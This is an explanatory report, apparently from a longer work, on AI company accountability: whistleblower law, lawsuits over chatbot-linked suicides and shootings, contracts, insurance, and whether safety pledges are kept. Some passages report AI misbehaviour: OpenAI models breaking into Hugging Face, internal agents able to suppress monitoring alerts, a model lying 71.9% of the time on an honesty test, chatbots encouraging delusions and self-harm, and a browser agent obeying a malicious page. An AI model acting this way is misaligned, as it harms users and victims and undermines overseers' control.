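Employees know more than any assessor, but they depend on the company for their pay and often for valuable shares. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released former employees from the promise.

California's SB 53 has since given some employees legal protection. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief directors and officers at least quarterly. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered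 breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

SB 53's protection is narrow in the same way as its definition of an incident. A reviewer who thought OpenAI should have told the police about Van Rootselaar would probably not have qualified, because a shooting that kills eight people is far below the catastrophic threshold. The law also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to embedded assessors or journalists.

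In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded assessments. This doesn't show that OpenAI fired them for holding that view, but the firings may make other employees more cautious about what they say to an assessor, particularly when OpenAI has to approve the conversation.

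## Who bears the cost of harm

Outside assessors can publish what a company did wrong, but they can't make it compensate anyone. Victims have to win in court or reach a settlement to get compensation. By December 2026, OpenAI was defending suits by ten US states, a Canadian province, and dozens of families and survivors. Most of their accusations are still untested.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What is hard when the product is a chatbot |
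| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The company owed the claimant a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the harm | Whether the duty extends to strangers whom a user hurts |
| Defective product | The design was unsafe and caused the injury, even if the company was careful | Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether a safer design was feasible |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Showing that anyone would have acted on the warning |
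| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | Whether "safe" is a factual promise or just advertising |

In these cases, "failure to warn" can mean not telling users about a danger in a product or not telling the police about a dangerous user. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of both, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province also claims "negligent entrustment", a theory courts have applied to people who lend a car to a known drunk driver. It argues that OpenAI let a user back onto ChatGPT after removing them for violent misuse.

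In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI to go ahead where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and it lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

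American companies also have two defences based on speech: the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Florida judge declined at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, and a widow in the university case argues that the First Amendment can't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers. Even social media companies can't always rely on it. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reported that a California judge rejected the defence and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial.

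### Proving that the chatbot caused it

A claimant usually has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the company's fault. Courts also ask whether a person's free decision came between the fault and the harm. Many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as such a decision, with exceptions where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person or had driven them to it.

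Chat logs preserve what the chatbot wrote, which gives families better evidence than they have in most suicides, but the logs can't establish what the user would have done without the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They argue that a safer design was possible because OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI answered that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

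OpenAI used similar figures about the Tumbler Ridge shooter in a motion whose full text became public on 7 December. It said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the claimants of quoting her conversations selectively. The totals mean little without the number of requests ChatGPT answered, and a single useful answer could matter more than many refusals. OpenAI also said her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer models and announced she would switch to another AI. If so, ChatGPT may have had less influence on her in the last months, though she still used it on the day of the attack.

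Claims about a missed police referral need a longer chain of causes. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The usual legal test is stricter and requires showing that the call probably would have prevented it. If, to use invented figures, there was an 80% chance that the call would have reached the right officers, a 70% chance that they would then have intervened, and a 70% chance that this would have stopped the attack, each step is likely, but the chance of all three is about 39%. A court that required more than 50% would reject the claim.

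### The main cases

| Case | Who is suing | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI: suicides and self-harm | Families in several US states | Agreement to settle in January 2026, terms undisclosed |
| ChatGPT: suicides and mental health | Families and users, mostly in San Francisco | Pending |
| Safety claims and children's data | Florida and eight other states | Pending in nine state courts |
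| Tumbler Ridge | 37 survivors and relatives; British Columbia and a school board | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases |
| Hugging Face break-in | California | Filed on 16 November |

The Character.AI cases began with a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to one of the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. A May 2025 ruling let most of her case proceed but didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused his death. Both companies then agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided that question.

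In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). Four more suits followed on 14 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and the lawyers expect these to join the same proceeding. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, while the state cases continued. The Daily Journal reported his reasoning that failure to warn depends on the risks a company knew about, and that the risk of users hurting others may differ from the risk of them hurting themselves. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

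A court can also order a company to act before trial, on much less proof than a verdict needs. In another April case, a woman said ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing.

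Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight later suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

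Consumer law could give voluntary pledges some legal force. As one example of false reassurance, the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Nobody could have sued OpenAI simply for breaking that promise, but a state can argue that the promise misled customers. A company could respond by promising less, or by making its promises too vague for a court to call false.

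Seven families sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge in April, and 30 more claimants sued in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the later claimants' lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. The province and the local school board filed their own case on 21 September. They want an unspecified sum to cover policing, health care and a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Governments often can't recover the cost of ordinary public services in such suits, which is probably why the province calls these costs "extraordinary, non-recurring".

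The claimants rely on *Tarasoff*, the 1976 California ruling that therapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that it has no such duty, because its relationship with a user is unlike a therapist's relationship with a patient who threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). It also denies that particular executives took part in the decision not to call the police. Sharma notes that no court had yet applied such a duty to an AI company.

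OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The place of trial could matter a great deal to the families, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and California courts generally don't. The province replies that OpenAI made the alleged decision at its California headquarters.

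California Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, alleging that its development of dangerous models is a "public nuisance", a claim that states have also brought against opioid makers, and that its safety promises are deceptive. He wants a judge to order new practices and make the company give up profits from its risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its reports and stronger safeguards since July.

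In an earlier case in Hawaii, OpenAI argued that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product (MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). That argument is less convincing when agents have broken into a real company. But Hugging Face suffered most of the damage, so California still has to explain how the public was harmed or endangered.

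### Is it safer not to look?

The Tumbler Ridge claimants can accuse OpenAI of ignoring a warning only because its software and staff found one. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, calls this a paradox, since a company that examines conversations may bear more responsibility than one that does not. Sharma lists a related claim, negligent undertaking, under which someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. OpenAI had said publicly that it would detect threats and refer them, which makes it easier to sue on that ground than a company that never offered to do so.

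Holding companies liable for harm because they saw warnings of it could discourage monitoring. Suppose two companies each have 100 users who are planning an attack. The first monitors its users and prevents 80 attacks, but courts hold it liable for 10 of the remaining 20 because its records show that staff saw the warnings. The second doesn't monitor its users, so all 100 attacks happen, but courts hold it liable for only 10. Both companies pay for the same number of attacks, although the first prevented 80. If courts instead treated the failure to monitor as careless, they might hold the second company liable for 30.

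Courts can hold companies liable for negligence over dangers they should have known about, as well as those they did know about. California takes this approach in its case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). A company that had done no monitoring would fare worse under this argument.

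Not knowing what a user planned helps a company more against some claims than others. It helps most against an accusation of aiding and abetting, which generally requires actual knowledge. It also helps when a third party commits the crime. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Ignorance helps little against a claim that the product's design was defective, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company knew about a particular user.

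The paradox is a real problem but a poor reason to stop monitoring. A large developer can hardly claim not to know that people discuss suicide and violence with chatbots, especially after OpenAI published its own estimates. Monitoring also prevents some of the harm that would lead to lawsuits. The incentive to avoid monitoring is probably stronger for small deployers, who could more plausibly say they never expected the danger.

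In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards. A rival that didn't moderate had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that penalty for moderating. Legislators could similarly protect AI companies that look for threats and follow a set procedure, while leaving them liable if they ignore what they find. Jeong advises companies to fix the criteria in advance, name who decides, and keep a record that nobody can alter, which would fit such a rule. He also warns that a company's own threshold for calling the police may not be the standard a court applies.

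Companies run a similar risk when they disclose problems. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research on how models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an injury as proof of earlier carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. That rule might not cover OpenAI's looser referral criteria, since the company apparently adopted them before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

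### When a shop's chatbot gets it wrong

Most businesses are more likely to face a small claim over a wrong answer than a suit over a death. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

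In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer sued the airline over a false answer from its website chatbot. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that its answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of that site more than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Since January 2026, California law has barred a version of Air Canada's first argument, so defendants there can't escape liability by claiming that an AI acted autonomously.

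Suppose a furniture shop builds its help desk on a developer's model and pays $400 a month for it. The chatbot promises refunds on made-to-order sofas, which the shop doesn't allow, and 500 customers each lose $300 by relying on that promise. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the shop owes them a total of $150,000. If its contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $4,800 from the developer, and probably nothing if the contract also requires the shop to check the model's answers. The shop could have avoided most of this loss by having the chatbot quote its refund policy word for word, or by sending refund questions to a person.

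Developers have had mixed results in lawsuits over false answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that the chatbot could be wrong. In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Warnings probably protect the developer of a general chatbot more than they protect an airline, because customers expect a company to know its own prices.

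### What contracts shift

Contracts shift much of the risk from developers to deployers and users. In its 2024 consumer terms, OpenAI told users to check answers for accuracy and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Its business terms also based the liability limit on a 12-month period. Business customers commonly have to cover the developer's costs if their own product leads to a lawsuit.

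These limits don't bind someone who never agreed to the contract, such as a student shot by a user, and many legal systems restrict how far a contract can limit liability for death or injury. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms is therefore mainly about who was at fault. The argument is also awkward for OpenAI because it knows many teenagers use its product.

Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to defend many of their paying customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, and to pay any resulting damages. Developers probably accept this risk because they chose the training data and because large customers would otherwise hesitate to buy. The promises have conditions. For example, Microsoft requires customers who build on its Azure service to use specified safeguards, and OpenAI excludes customers who switch off its safety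 features, so customers have a financial reason to keep these protections on. Developers don't usually make a comparable promise about other harmful output, such as bad medical advice or an invented refund policy.

### What insurers cover

Insurers have begun to exclude chatbots' mistakes from ordinary business liability insurance. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a still wider exclusion that would remove claims arising from almost any use of AI from policies covering directors and professional errors. Insurers can choose whether to add such wording, so two businesses with apparently similar policies may have very different protection.

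Specialists sell some of the missing cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. If a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay, but it might not help the furniture shop if the shop's chatbot was wrong about refunds from the start.

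The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Even $300 million would be a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors over pirated books. Insurers also worry about many claims at once. They can spread the risk of unrelated fires across thousands of shops, but one faulty model used by all those shops could mislead their customers in the same week.

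There is little public evidence that better safeguards earn lower premiums. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and may refuse one it considers unreliable, and the start-up AIUC links its insurance to an audit of a customer's AI agents. Both practices give a company some reason to improve, but neither shows how much a given safeguard saves. Insurers normally work this out from past claims, and there are few for AI. Confidential settlements such as Character.AI's add to the difficulty because insurers can't see what a failure cost. Insurance against hacking developed in a similar way. Many insurers began to require measures such as two-step logins only after they learned from heavy ransomware losses around 2020 which precautions mattered.

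## How far practice matches stated principles

Courts examine one company and one case at a time, while watchdog groups and academics have studied more broadly whether AI companies do what they say. A company can fall short by breaking a promise, by weakening it before having to act on it, or by keeping it in a form that doesn't change what the company does.

### Broken promises

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it still hadn't done so by 3 June 2026, the cutoff date for the index's evidence. Anyone can check a promise like this by looking for the published document.

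xAI made an equally clear promise in August 2025. Its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher's article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety promises and campaigns for stricter rules. But xAI's reply, as she reports it, concerned the scope of the rule and not the score.

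### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Most safety promises are more open to dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own Preparedness Framework required, and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI denied the claim, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

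OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving staff or sabotaging research, before a model rated High in cybersecurity enters "large-scale internal deployment", or heavy use inside the company. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

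OpenAI responded that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

The text gives OpenAI some support. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears next to the disputed requirement, but it is in the column that describes the risk, and the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. A separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. That rule would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating alone were enough to trigger the disputed requirement. But the plain wording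 of the requirement favours the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said it didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on an ability it couldn't measure well. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also reported that US government testers at CAISI saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of security work. This fell short of OpenAI's definition, which requires a model to be able to complete something like a cyberattack without direction, but it was a reason for caution.

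California's attorney general could take the matter to court, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the wording before it released the model, since SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks.

The argument became less theoretical in July, when other OpenAI models acted on their own for days and broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company had monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. If OpenAI had followed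 the stricter reading in February, it might have built better monitoring sooner. It might also have made no difference, because the disputed rule covers internal deployment and the break-in happened during a test.

### Promises weakened in advance

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't provide the safeguards required at a given threshold. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

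The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Fortune reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped its earlier promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

The newer promises are harder to break. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither company said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

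None of these changes broke a rule, so a list of violations would leave them out. They may still matter more than a single violation because they affect every later model.

However, a weaker promise doesn't always lead to weaker conduct. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, it paused the general release of new advanced models. This pause covers only releases, and the company can end it whenever it likes. Outsiders could have used the old commitment to demand a pause in development.

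### Promises kept on paper

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written with SB 53 and other laws in mind, divides risk into four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three tiers for every category and to apply matching protections. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

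OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under the framework. But according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just illustrated.

The Midas Project considers the missing tiers a violation of SB 53. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, in which case the dispute is about whether it had to publish them. Either way, the company has produced the document the law requires, and outsiders can't tell whether that document has influenced any release.

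Gallagher sees a related problem at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. By Gallagher's account, the framework has legal force but attaches no binding protections to the risk tiers it defines, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is not legally binding. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it complied, because the framework requires so little.

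### Counting kept promises

These cases come largely from critics who were looking for failures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) instead covers all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that the answer was yes.

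The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 53% figure is the share of promises for which companies had published evidence, not the share they kept. A company that did the work without describing it publicly scored zero, the same as one that did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since thieves could use the details. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

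The scores can also be too generous. A company with a bug bounty gets a yes however little it pays, and the score doesn't show whether the company would have run the bounty without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example after six months. That would help with both problems if companies also reported what had changed.

### Grading by experts

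The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers examined evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the areas.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
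| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with more to report may be more willing to answer. But answering is also one of the indicators, and it gives the reviewers evidence they can't get elsewhere, so some of these companies' lead may come from cooperating with the institute.

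Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. This probably matters most for the "existential safety" grade, which covers plans for keeping much more powerful AI under control. A reviewer who thinks nobody knows how to do that will give every company a low grade, so the order of the companies is more informative than their grades.

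Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls. The objection has some merit, since one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral also failed on governance, because the company could publish a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its weights.

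The column on current harms is the closest to the daily work of safeguards teams. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do better in it than Meta, although Meta finished above both overall. Even this column is based on benchmark scores, watermarking, privacy, military use and the handling of major incidents. It has no indicator for how often a company bans the wrong user or how quickly a person reads a conversation flagged for suicide risk.

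### Counting words and documents

George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes how Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by reading the companies' websites and technical documents and questioning the chatbots. On their websites, only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar, and none of the four companies identified who was accountable for harm. Terms for responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words in the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

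The missing statement about accountability is a real gap. The word counts in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) are weak evidence of one, because companies may describe the same work in other terms. The paper found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. As Wilfley and colleagues suggest, the preference for "safety" may narrow what OpenAI considers its responsibility, but it doesn't mean that the company does little. The chatbots' vague answers about fairness are also weak evidence, since a chatbot's answers are not a reliable guide to how its developer trained it.

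For its AI Agent Index, a team led by the University of Cambridge looked for safety documents on 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only four agents had a system card of their own, according to the university's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside testing for 23.

Many companies rely on the safety report for the underlying model, usually GPT, Claude or Gemini. Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that this isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. A model that declines to reveal a password in a chat might still, as part of a browser agent, follow instructions on a malicious web page and send the password to a stranger. The most capable products were among the least documented. Safety information was missing from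 64% of the relevant fields for browser agents and 43% for chat agents.

The index shows that customers can't check whether the other 26 agents are safe or whether their makers kept their promises. It doesn't show that the agents are unsafe or that any promise was broken. It also shows that safety reporting mostly ends with the developer, although the risk continues into the deployer's product.

### Evidence from recorded incidents

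In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database. They used software to search the reports for signs of practices that the EU AI Act, European data protection law or a voluntary American standard calls for. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act describes.

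Of the incidents that companies found through their own monitoring, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the Act, compared with 5.3% of those found by journalists, users, regulators or other outsiders. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring may be the most useful single improvement a company can make.

This comparison is partly circular because the software judged whether a company monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light. A company that finds a fault through monitoring has monitoring, so nearly all such cases were bound to pass. The groups also differ greatly in size: the 87.5% represents 21 of 24 incidents, and the 5.3% about 24 of 456. Slightly more of the compliant cases were therefore discovered by outsiders than by the companies.

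The voluntary American standard allows a somewhat fairer test, because it also covers how a company responds, what it tells people and whether it withdraws the system. Compliance was high or moderate in 95.8% of the incidents that companies found themselves, compared with 58.1% of the others. The ratio between these rates is 1.65, down from about 17 in the previous test. The researchers acknowledge that even this smaller difference may exist because well-run companies are better at both finding incidents and complying with the standard.

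A public record can't show everything a company did. A news story about a faulty hiring tool may never mention whether its maker monitored it. Mumtaz and colleagues had a category for insufficient evidence, but they counted most cases with no mention of monitoring as non-compliant with Article 72. Faults that a company finds and fixes quietly never enter the database. Only 5% of the 480 incidents came to light through internal monitoring, a far smaller share than in Microsoft's internal records, which include many outages that rarely make the news.

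The 77.1% also doesn't measure lawbreaking, because Article 72 covers only high-risk systems and the rules for those systems don't apply yet. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious misuse, scams and impersonation, which take up much of a safeguards team's time.

Product withdrawals can be counted with less guesswork because they are usually public. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of the incidents, but typically only after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. xAI's handling of Grok's sexualised images followed the same pattern.

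### What goes wrong inside companies

Staff can sincerely support a principle and still fail to carry it out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 of people who build AI systems or work on making them responsible. It found that, over that time, practitioners had learned more about the risks, their work had become more professional and routine, and companies had come to use more guidelines, documentation and software tools. Some companies had also begun to consult users and outside specialists.

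But many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often didn't fit their work. For example, software that checks whether a lending model treats men and women equally examines only one kind of decision, so it is little use to someone responsible for a chatbot that will discuss anything. A general guideline may be no more useful if it doesn't tell an engineer what to do differently at launch.

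People who see a problem may also lack the authority to stop the product, and more training would not fix that. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

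The review is a limited guide to the largest developers. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, which record what people say about their work. Only three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The studies cover AI work across industry, so they may describe a bank's fairness team better than a team at Anthropic that looks for hackers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, although their findings are unflattering to the industry.

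### Pressure to launch

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, his account shows a weakness in strict promises. The more crossing a threshold would hurt a company, the stronger its motive to find that a model hasn't crossed it. OpenAI had the same motive when it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

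Pressure can also affect whether a company publishes safety documentation before or after it releases a model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the suspicion is right, people used a new frontier model for a week before Google published its safety documentation.

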